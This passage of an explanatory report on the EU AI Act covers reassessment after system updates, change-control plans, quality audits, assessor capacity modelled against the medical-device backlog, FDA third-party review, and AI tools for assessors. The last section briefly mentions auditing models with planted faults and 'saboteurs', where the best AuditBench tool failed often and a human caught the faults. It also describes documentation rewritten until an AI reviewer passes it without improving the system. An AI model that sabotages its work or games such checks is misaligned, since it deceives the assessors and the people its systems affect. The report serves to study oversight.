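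A provider that builds its system on another company's general-purpose model does not control when new versions appear. CERRE gives the example of a hiring-tool vendor that replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. A provider may also have to switch models because its supplier withdraws the old one.

Using the system at the festivals might change its purpose. CERRE considers a move from one Annex III use to another substantial, but finds the law unclear about expansion within one use. A certificate for "identifying banned visitors at venue gates" may cover festivals. But festival crowds come at night and may wear face paint, so the earlier tests might not apply, and the change could affect compliance even if the purpose is the same. A sale to an immigration authority would clearly be a new purpose.

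The company might also want to try its new model at a single gate before installing it everywhere. CERRE points out that a trial within a product already on sale could count as development or as use of the modified system. If it counts as use, the company would need the new assessment first. The Act has a separate route for tests in real conditions, but it requires a registered plan, official oversight and the informed consent of the people tested, which would be difficult to get from a football crowd.

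The answers would differ if the company had sold its first copy before December 2027. The Act applies to older systems only after "significant changes in their designs", a phrase the European Union's amendment does not define. A new underlying model would surely qualify. Selling the unchanged software to festivals might not, because the design is the same. The company could therefore move an older system to a new setting without any assessment, but it probably could not do this with a certified system.

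### Small changes that add up

Several minor updates can add up to a change that would not be allowed in a single update. Suppose each of six updates raises the stadium software's rate of false alerts by 0.002 percentage points. Together they raise it from 0.04% to 0.052%, which is over the limit, although each increase looked negligible.

Testing each update against the previous version would probably not reveal this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.040% to 0.042%, an assessor would need about 16 million innocent visitors for each version. Running the same recorded images through both versions takes fewer images, because only those on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. Comparing every update with the version the notified body certified is also better, because the differences then accumulate in the test results too.

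CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. It presents them as a safeguard in a fairly permissive system, where routine updates would normally need no new assessment. Such a system would benefit companies that update software often, and Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series of papers. CERRE acknowledges, though, that the checks would make more work for companies that update often.

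A system's performance can change even when the system itself does not. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, as its plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate. But the other two systems were tested with the old estimates, so the ward system may now raise its alarms too late. No provider has made a substantial modification, and an assessor who examined each system separately might find nothing wrong.

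### Plans approved in advance

The United States has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The ordinary rules still apply to other changes.

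A plan for the tumour software might allow retraining twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it missed no more than 5% of tumours, overall and in each main patient group, on scans the developers had never seen.

A manufacturer can get an inadequate version past even a strict test by trying often enough. Suppose each such version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests ten of them, each on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the manufacturer to report the failures too.

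The AI Act requires similar information but in much less detail. The technical documentation must describe the planned changes and how the provider will keep the system compliant, but the Act does not set a format or specify how broad a plan may be. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose the breadth of their plans strategically. A narrow plan is easy to assess but covers few updates, while a broad one requires the notified body to judge changes that have not happened yet. A vague promise to "retrain as needed" would exempt almost any change from reassessment.

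The FDA itself reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, a notified body paid by the provider reviews the plan for the stadium software, while the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan. An authority can challenge a bad plan later, but by then the provider may have released several updates under it.

### Auditing the company as well as the system

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of an AI system is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or if nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. A system that keeps learning may get worse after the inspection. Suppose the stadium software learns from guards, who confirm or reject each alert. If the guards too readily confirm false alerts about one group, the software learns from their mistakes and flags that group more often. An opaque system may behave unexpectedly when conditions change, even if its parameters stay the same.

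An assessor therefore also needs to know how the company notices such problems and what it does about them. Jacobs and colleagues add that only repeated checks can show whether a company follows its written procedures. For both reasons, they want notified bodies to audit the quality management system and keep monitoring it after they issue the certificate.

The argument for reassessment is strongest for systems that learn in use. For a fixed model, a large test can give a reliable error rate under the conditions it covers, even if the model is opaque. But the test cannot show how the next version will perform, or how the current one will perform with a different group of people.

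When a notified body audits the quality system, it examines the company's procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, record-keeping, changes to the system, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The best way to check these procedures is to follow one real change from start to finish. For the June retraining, the auditor could ask who approved the new images, which tests the engineers ran, who saw the results by group and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release. Complaints from stadiums should lead to an investigation that the auditor can find in the records.

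Auditors can check only a sample. If a company made 100 small updates and skipped the required tests for five of them, an auditor who examined ten at random would have a 58% chance of missing all five.

An audit of the company's procedures is also weak evidence that the software works. The company may follow them perfectly and still miss a fault because its standard test contains no images taken under floodlights. TÜV Rheinland's repeated audits of PIP did not reveal what was in the implants. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want the notified body to assess the system itself as well.

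The amendment extends a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, so auditors may have less to examine at these companies. The European Union also dropped a plan to make a template for monitoring after sale compulsory. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for biometric systems begin.

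### Surveillance and the life of a certificate

Point 5 of Annex VII sets out the surveillance that follows approval. The provider must give the notified body the information it needs and access to the places where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems. The notified body must carry out periodic audits and send the provider a report on each. It may, but need not, test certified systems again during these audits.

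Annex VII does not set how often the audits must take place. The Medical Devices Regulation requires them at least once every 12 months, so the maker of the tumour software will be audited every year, but the stadium company might not be. A notified body that competes for clients has a reason to choose longer intervals, unless the coordination group of notified bodies agrees on a minimum frequency.

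The amendment left Article 44's limits on certificates unchanged. A certificate lasts at most four years for systems listed in Annex III, such as the stadium software, and at most five years for AI in regulated products. After a reassessment, the notified body can extend it for further periods, each up to the same length. A supplement lasts only as long as the certificate it belongs to. The stadium company would need a reassessment by January 2032 even if it changed nothing.

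### Whether the fear of endless reassessment was justified

In 2020, the Commission expected that systems which keep learning might need repeated assessments, and critics feared that assessors would never finish. The law requires far less reassessment than that. A provider with a good plan can retrain its system and adjust its settings without a new assessment, and a supplement can cover many of the changes the provider did not foresee. Apart from audits, such a provider may need its notified body only when it renews the certificate, replaces the model or enters a new market.

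The fear could still prove right for providers that build on general-purpose models and replace those models often. It could also prove right if notified bodies decide that every measurable difference "affects" compliance. Providers might then put off updates, including ones that correct known faults.

Under the present rules, systems seem more likely to be reassessed too rarely than too often. The provider writes the plan, decides which changes to report and pays the body that judges them. Unless the Commission's guidelines set a clear threshold, a provider that wants to avoid a new assessment can usually argue that its latest update was routine.

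## Matching the workload to the number of assessors

How often systems need reassessment will largely determine whether the EU has enough assessors. A simple model shows why:

yearly load = new systems × days per first assessment + systems in use × (reassessments per year × days per reassessment + surveillance days)

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 5,000 systems need a notified body when the duties begin, and no others appear later. A first assessment takes 40 assessor-days. Each year after that, each system needs two reassessments of 10 assessor-days each and 5 assessor-days of surveillance.

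- The first round takes 5,000 × 40 = 200,000 assessor-days.
- Every later year takes 5,000 × (2 × 10 + 5) = 125,000 assessor-days.

After holidays, training and administration, an assessor may have 180 days a year for this work. Finishing the first round in one year would therefore take about 1,110 assessors, and each later year would take about 694.

If there are only 300 assessors, they supply 54,000 days a year and complete 1,350 first assessments in the first year. In the second year, those 1,350 systems need 33,750 days of reassessment and surveillance, which leaves time for 506 new systems. In the third year, there is time for 190. Reassessment and surveillance of 2,160 systems would take all 54,000 days, so the total never exceeds that number and the other 2,840 systems never get a first assessment.

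The assessors could deal with new applications first and finish the first round in under four years. But they would have to ignore every update in the meantime, and afterwards they would be able to do less than half of each year's work.

| Change to the assumptions | First round, in assessor-days | Each later year | Assessors needed in later years | Result with 300 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
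| None | 200,000 | 125,000 | 694 | Queue never clears |
| Half as many systems | 100,000 | 62,500 | 347 | Queue never clears |
| First assessments take 20 days | 100,000 | 125,000 | 694 | Queue never clears |
| One reassessment every two years | 200,000 | 50,000 | 278 | Queue clears in the tenth year |

The frequency of reassessment matters most. Faster first assessments help at the start, but the yearly work on systems that already have certificates still stalls the queue. The number of systems affects both kinds of work and is the least certain figure.

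The model is optimistic in treating all assessors as interchangeable and assuming that applications arrive evenly. If applications arrive at random and vary in how long they take to assess, the average wait for a single team that is busy 80% of the time is four times the length of an average assessment. If the team is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 19 times the length of an assessment. Waits would be much shorter with a large pool of assessors, but a notified body may have only one team for face recognition.

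### What one assessment takes

The most detailed estimates are in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the Commission. A manager with experience of regulation and standards told them that an average product might take two days of document review and five days of testing. A complex one could easily take two or three times as long. From this they calculated a fee of €18,200 for 49 hours of work, at €300 to €400 an hour. For a product that already goes to a notified body under another law, they reduced the fee to €14,400 because some of the testing would overlap.

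Their 49 hours include 14 for the training data and 19 for robustness and accuracy. That is very little for medical AI, where having two radiologists relabel 500 scans, one of the data checks described earlier, takes 50 hours by itself. Experts at a workshop for the study also thought that its allowance for testing might be too low, because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

The audit of the quality management system takes longer. Renda and colleagues estimate that it costs a company with 100 employees €32,550 to €65,100 at €1,550 a day, or 21 to 42 assessor-days. Assessing the system itself adds seven days, so a company with one AI system needs 28 to 49 days in total, which makes the 40 days in the model plausible. A company with ten systems needs only one audit, so its average is about 9 to 11 days per system. The yearly audit afterwards takes two people two days and costs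 about €9,000.

For a company without a quality management system, the one-off cost of setting one up and getting a first product assessed is €193,000 to €330,050. About a third of that pays for outside auditors and reviewers, and most of the rest covers the company's own work.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment used lower figures. It estimated that reviewing each system would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500, with no separate days for testing. It put the total cost for the EU at around €100 million, excluding audits of quality systems. At €3,000 a day, that would pay for about 33,000 assessor-days a year, or 185 assessors. The Commission's assumptions about investment imply that these assessors would review about 19,000 systems.

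Security certification is a useful comparison because it takes similar technical skill. Renda and colleagues report that a quick French scheme costs €25,000 to €35,000 per product and takes around three months, while a Dutch one costs €40,000 on average and takes up to two months. At €400 an hour, those prices would pay for 8 to 13 assessor-days. Study participants also warned that fees for AI assessment could rise at first, when many providers would apply to only a few notified bodies.

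None of these estimates covers reassessments. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) regularly surveys all the notified bodies in that field for the Commission. By February 2026, they had received 9,724 applications to change existing certificates under the Medical Devices Regulation. Averaged over the time those certificates have existed, that is very roughly one application per certificate every two or three years, far fewer than the two a year in the model. AI software probably changes more often than the average device, but the law lets providers make planned changes without a new assessment.

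With one reassessment every two years and four days of surveillance, the yearly load in the model falls to 45,000 assessor-days, or the work of 250 assessors. Three hundred assessors could then clear the queue in just over seven years. Certificates for biometric systems last at most four years, so the first ones would expire long before the last applicants received theirs.

### The medical-device backlog

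The EU has already tried to put a whole industry through stricter assessment. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 required manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already on sale that needed assessment by a notified body, and notified bodies to obtain new designations before they could issue any. The rules were due to apply from May 2020. According to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page, legislators postponed that by a year in April 2020, early in the pandemic. In 2023 they extended the deadline for devices with older certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to a continuing lack of capacity at the notified bodies.

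In February 2021, shortly before the new rules applied, notified bodies had received 1,840 applications and issued 224 certificates. The Austrian National Public Health Institute gives these totals for later years:

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 27 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
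| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The difference of almost 15,000 in the last row is not the number of devices waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates, some manufacturers withdrew, and a few notified bodies changed how they count. The wait is still long. When a manufacturer needs certificates for both its quality system and a product, about half of the notified bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing the contract, and another 31% take 19 to 24 months.

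The delays have affected which devices are on sale. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists patients' late access to devices among the problems that reform should solve. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges.

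### Too few assessors, poor applications or slow designation?

Slow designation was probably most harmful in the early years. Six years after the law's adoption, the EU had only 39 notified bodies for devices and laboratory tests. The EU has gained just two since early 2025, so designation explains little of the recent delay. Designation still causes some problems, because the most common reason for refusing an application is that the device falls outside the notified body's designation.

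Incomplete applications are now a larger problem. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete, and 15 said fewer than a quarter were. Each incomplete application needs at least one more round of questions, which takes assessors' time without producing a certificate.

Manufacturers also cause delays. In an earlier round of the survey, with data to December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of 52 notified bodies had clients who asked to submit their documents later than planned. Almost all of the 48 said this disrupted their schedules. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports from the 2025 data that the manufacturer has the file for 58% of the time in an average procedure. If a procedure takes 18 months, the notified body has the file for about seven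 and a half months, so doubling the number of assessors might save less than four months.

The evidence for a shortage of assessors is weaker than the long waits suggest. Forty-eight of the 52 notified bodies were accepting new clients at the end of 2025, and by February 2026 they had cited a lack of resources in only 30 refusals. But these figures all come from the notified bodies, which would rather blame their clients for delays than themselves. An understaffed body can also accept a client, collect the fee and let the client wait.

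Judging by staff numbers, the work appears to be very labour-intensive. At the end of 2025, notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff assessing devices and laboratory tests, almost the same number as six months earlier. If each worked 180 days a year, they would supply about 880,000 assessor-days. Notified bodies issued about 6,700 certificates in the year to February 2026, which works out at about 130 assessor-days per certificate.

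This overstates the staff time an assessment takes, because the same people also carry out surveillance and handle changes. Many devices also need checks that software does not, such as whether an implant is sterile. Even so, 130 days is so far above the 2021 estimates that they were probably too low. If each first assessment in the model took 130 days, finishing the first round in a year would take about 3,600 assessors.

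The Commission proposed a reform in December 2025. According to a UK government memorandum, certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews based on risk. *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026), by the consultancy Casus Consulting, adds that surveillance audits could take place every two years instead of every year where justifiable, and that notified bodies would have to review fewer files. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes a separate draft regulation on notified bodies' deadlines and how they quote prices. Deadlines would be hard to enforce at present because only 17 of the 53 notified bodies have a system that can provide data on how long certification takes.

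### Where AI differs

The device extensions did limited harm because the products already had certificates under the older rules, but a new face-recognition system has no earlier certificate. If legislators postpone the AI rules again, companies can sell such systems without any outside assessment under the Act. If they keep the date and there are no notified bodies, companies that need a notified body's assessment cannot sell their systems.

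The first round of assessments should be smaller because the AI Act at first exempts most systems already on the market, whereas existing devices had to get new certificates if their risk class required a notified body. AI software is also easier to retest than a physical device.

On the other hand, the device bodies had decades of experience and thousands of staff when their rules changed, while notified bodies for biometric systems have to start almost from nothing. The 1,110 assessors in the model's first round would equal almost a quarter of the people who now assess devices and laboratory tests.

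For AI in medical devices, the problem is instead timing. The duties for this AI begin in August 2028, between the two final deadlines for older devices. The same notified bodies will therefore have to start assessing AI under the new law just as they face a last rush of device applications. This overlap makes Team-NB's prediction of bottlenecks towards the end of the period look more plausible.

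### Outside reviewers for the FDA

The United States has used private reviewers for some medical devices since a law of 1997. They examine applications under the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The reviewer sends the file and a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision and is supposed to do so within 30 days. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives the results by financial year, which begins in October:

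| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Files closed so far | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Devices cleared | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| Devices found not equivalent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Files withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| FDA requests for more information | 19 | 19 | 19 | 7 |
| Average days from application to decision | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |

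Few manufacturers use the FDA's third-party 510(k) review programme. *FDA 510(k) Clearances* (2026), a website that compiles public FDA data, counts 2,749 clearances in ten months of 2026, so outside reviewers probably handle only 2% to 3% of the total. The trade publication Citeline's *FDA Reattempts Guidance On Third-Party 510(k) Review Program* calls the programme's record since 1997 "lackluster". The FDA lists nine reviewing organisations, but two of them handled 96% of the files. Approving more organisations does not add much capacity if manufacturers don't use them.

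It is not clearly faster either. The same website gives an average of 151 days for all 510(k) clearances in 2026, close to the programme's averages for 2023 to 2025. The lower figure for 2026 will probably rise, because the slowest files are still open.

The reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 devices whose files the FDA had closed. They may not have been lenient, since manufacturers can correct faults during the review, and some may give up before the file reaches the FDA. But the FDA found nine of the devices not equivalent, and manufacturers withdrew 16 other applications. The agency also had to ask for more information about once for every four files. It therefore repeats part of the work, which limits how much time the programme can save.

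That repetition also catches mistakes. In the EU, a notified body's approval is normally enough to put a system on the market, so an error like those nine could go unnoticed until the system harmed someone.

### Spreading the work over time

Staggered deadlines would reduce the peak number of assessors needed. If a quarter of the 5,000 systems in the model had to comply each year, the number needed would rise from 278 in the first year to 799 in the fourth, then settle at 694. The peak would still be high, but well below the 1,110 needed without staggering, and notified bodies would have three more years to recruit. The AI Act sets only two deadlines, eight months apart.

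A later deadline helps only if companies don't all wait for it. To benefit from the 2023 extension, most device manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June that year, the largest increase between surveys. Legislators could set a similar date for AI providers to apply, well before they need a certificate. But many manufacturers who applied on time were then slow to submit their documents, so AI providers should have to submit a complete file by that date.

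Assessing the riskiest systems first reduces the harm done by a shortage of assessors, though not the total work. If 300 assessors can look after only 2,160 systems, these should be the most dangerous ones. An authority would have to rank the applications, since a notified body that chooses its own clients may prefer large companies with simple products. The authority would also have to decide what happens to the systems that the assessors cannot cover. Banning them could ruin small companies that have done nothing wrong, and allowing them on sale provisionally would weaken the rule.

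### Examining fewer systems in depth

Notified bodies already examine only a sample of the files for some medium-risk medical devices. For AI, sampling would suit a company that has adapted its diagnostic software for 50 hospitals. Examining five versions for 40 days each and the other 45 for two days each would take 290 assessor-days, instead of 2,000 for examining all 50 at 40 days each.

A sample can miss the bad versions. Suppose ten of the 50 perform badly because of poor local data. A random sample of five has a 31% chance of including none of them. An assessor can do better by first running a short test on all 50 and then choosing the worst for the sample. Sampling makes more sense if the versions share a model and differ only in settings than if the company has retrained each one.

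Relying on the quality-system audit instead of examining every system saves time for companies with many products. By the 2021 estimates, a company with ten systems needs up to 42 days for the audit and 70 for the systems. Examining only three of the systems would reduce the total from 112 days to 63. For a company with one system, the audit is most of the work, so there is little to save. The risk is trusting procedures too much, as with the breast implants that TÜV Rheinland never had inspected. Legislators rejected a similar shortcut for AI in products in 2026.

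### Adding capacity from elsewhere

Public test facilities can share expensive equipment and secret test data among many notified bodies. The EU has tried this for the riskiest laboratory tests, such as those for HIV and hepatitis. Its reference laboratories have been available to check these products since October 2024. By February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, notified bodies had received applications covering 357 products in the laboratories' fields, but the laboratories had scheduled or completed performance checks for only 81. They had made more progress with routine testing of production batches, completing 841. A public laboratory for AI would probably need a similar start-up period, so it would have to open well before December 2027 to help with the first applications.

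In 2021, the European Commission expected free access to testing centres to reduce small companies' costs. Access could also help notified bodies if companies came to them with better test results. But the centres would compete with notified bodies for staff.

Recognising foreign assessors would add people from outside the EU. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can satisfy regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil. The EU is not a full member, but its notified bodies can combine such an audit with their own. By the end of 2025 they had issued 1,620 Medical Devices Regulation certificates this way, about 9% of the total. Combining audits avoids duplicate visits, but each notified body still makes its own decision.

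The AI Act allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU, which partly addresses ITIF's 2020 complaint that foreign laboratories could not do the compulsory tests. But an agreement takes years to negotiate, and other countries may not have spare AI assessors either. Recognising foreign assessments works better for measurements that any competent laboratory can repeat, such as an error rate on a fixed set of images, than for judgements about European discrimination law.

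The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, requires member states to strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026. This is a year before most of the Act's duties begin, and the aim is to prevent bottlenecks from keeping products off the market. As of early December 2026, it is too early to judge the result. The duty is weak, because a state that tries but fails has still complied, and the law does not specify how many notified bodies are enough. The new bodies will also compete with AI assessors for cybersecurity specialists.

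### AI tools for assessors

AI could save assessors a lot of time, but its error rates vary widely by task. In the experiments with planted faults described earlier, even the best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of attempts, and the audit of the saboteurs succeeded only because a person read the results. No published trial seems to have measured how many assessor-days such tools save in a complete conformity assessment, or how many faults assessors miss when they use them.

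Checking whether an application is complete is the safest use. A tool could compare the file with the list of required documents before the provider submits it, and a mistake would waste only a few minutes. Since most notified bodies receive mainly incomplete files, this could save more time than a tool that helps assessors read faster. Halving the document review time in the 2021 estimate would save only 8 of the 49 hours.

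Automation could save more time in marking test answers. As calculated earlier, an expert who spends one minute on each of 60,000 answers needs 125 assessor-days. If an AI tool marks them instead and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones as failures, an expert can check the roughly 600 false alarms in 10 hours.

Failures that the tool misses are more serious, because nobody looks at those answers again. If it misses one failure in five, a system that fails once in 800 cases will seem to fail only once in 1,000, and could be passed even though its failure rate is above the limit. The assessor therefore has to measure the tool's error rate first, on answers that experts have already marked. That test set must contain plenty of real failures, including some that are hard to recognise.

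A provider could also use an AI model to rewrite its technical documentation until an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong with it, without improving the system. If many notified bodies relied on the same model, they would tend to miss the same faults, and a provider refused by one could not be sure of a better check from another. Assessors can reduce both risks by using AI mainly to run and mark tests on the system itself, and by having people check a random sample of the answers the tool passed.
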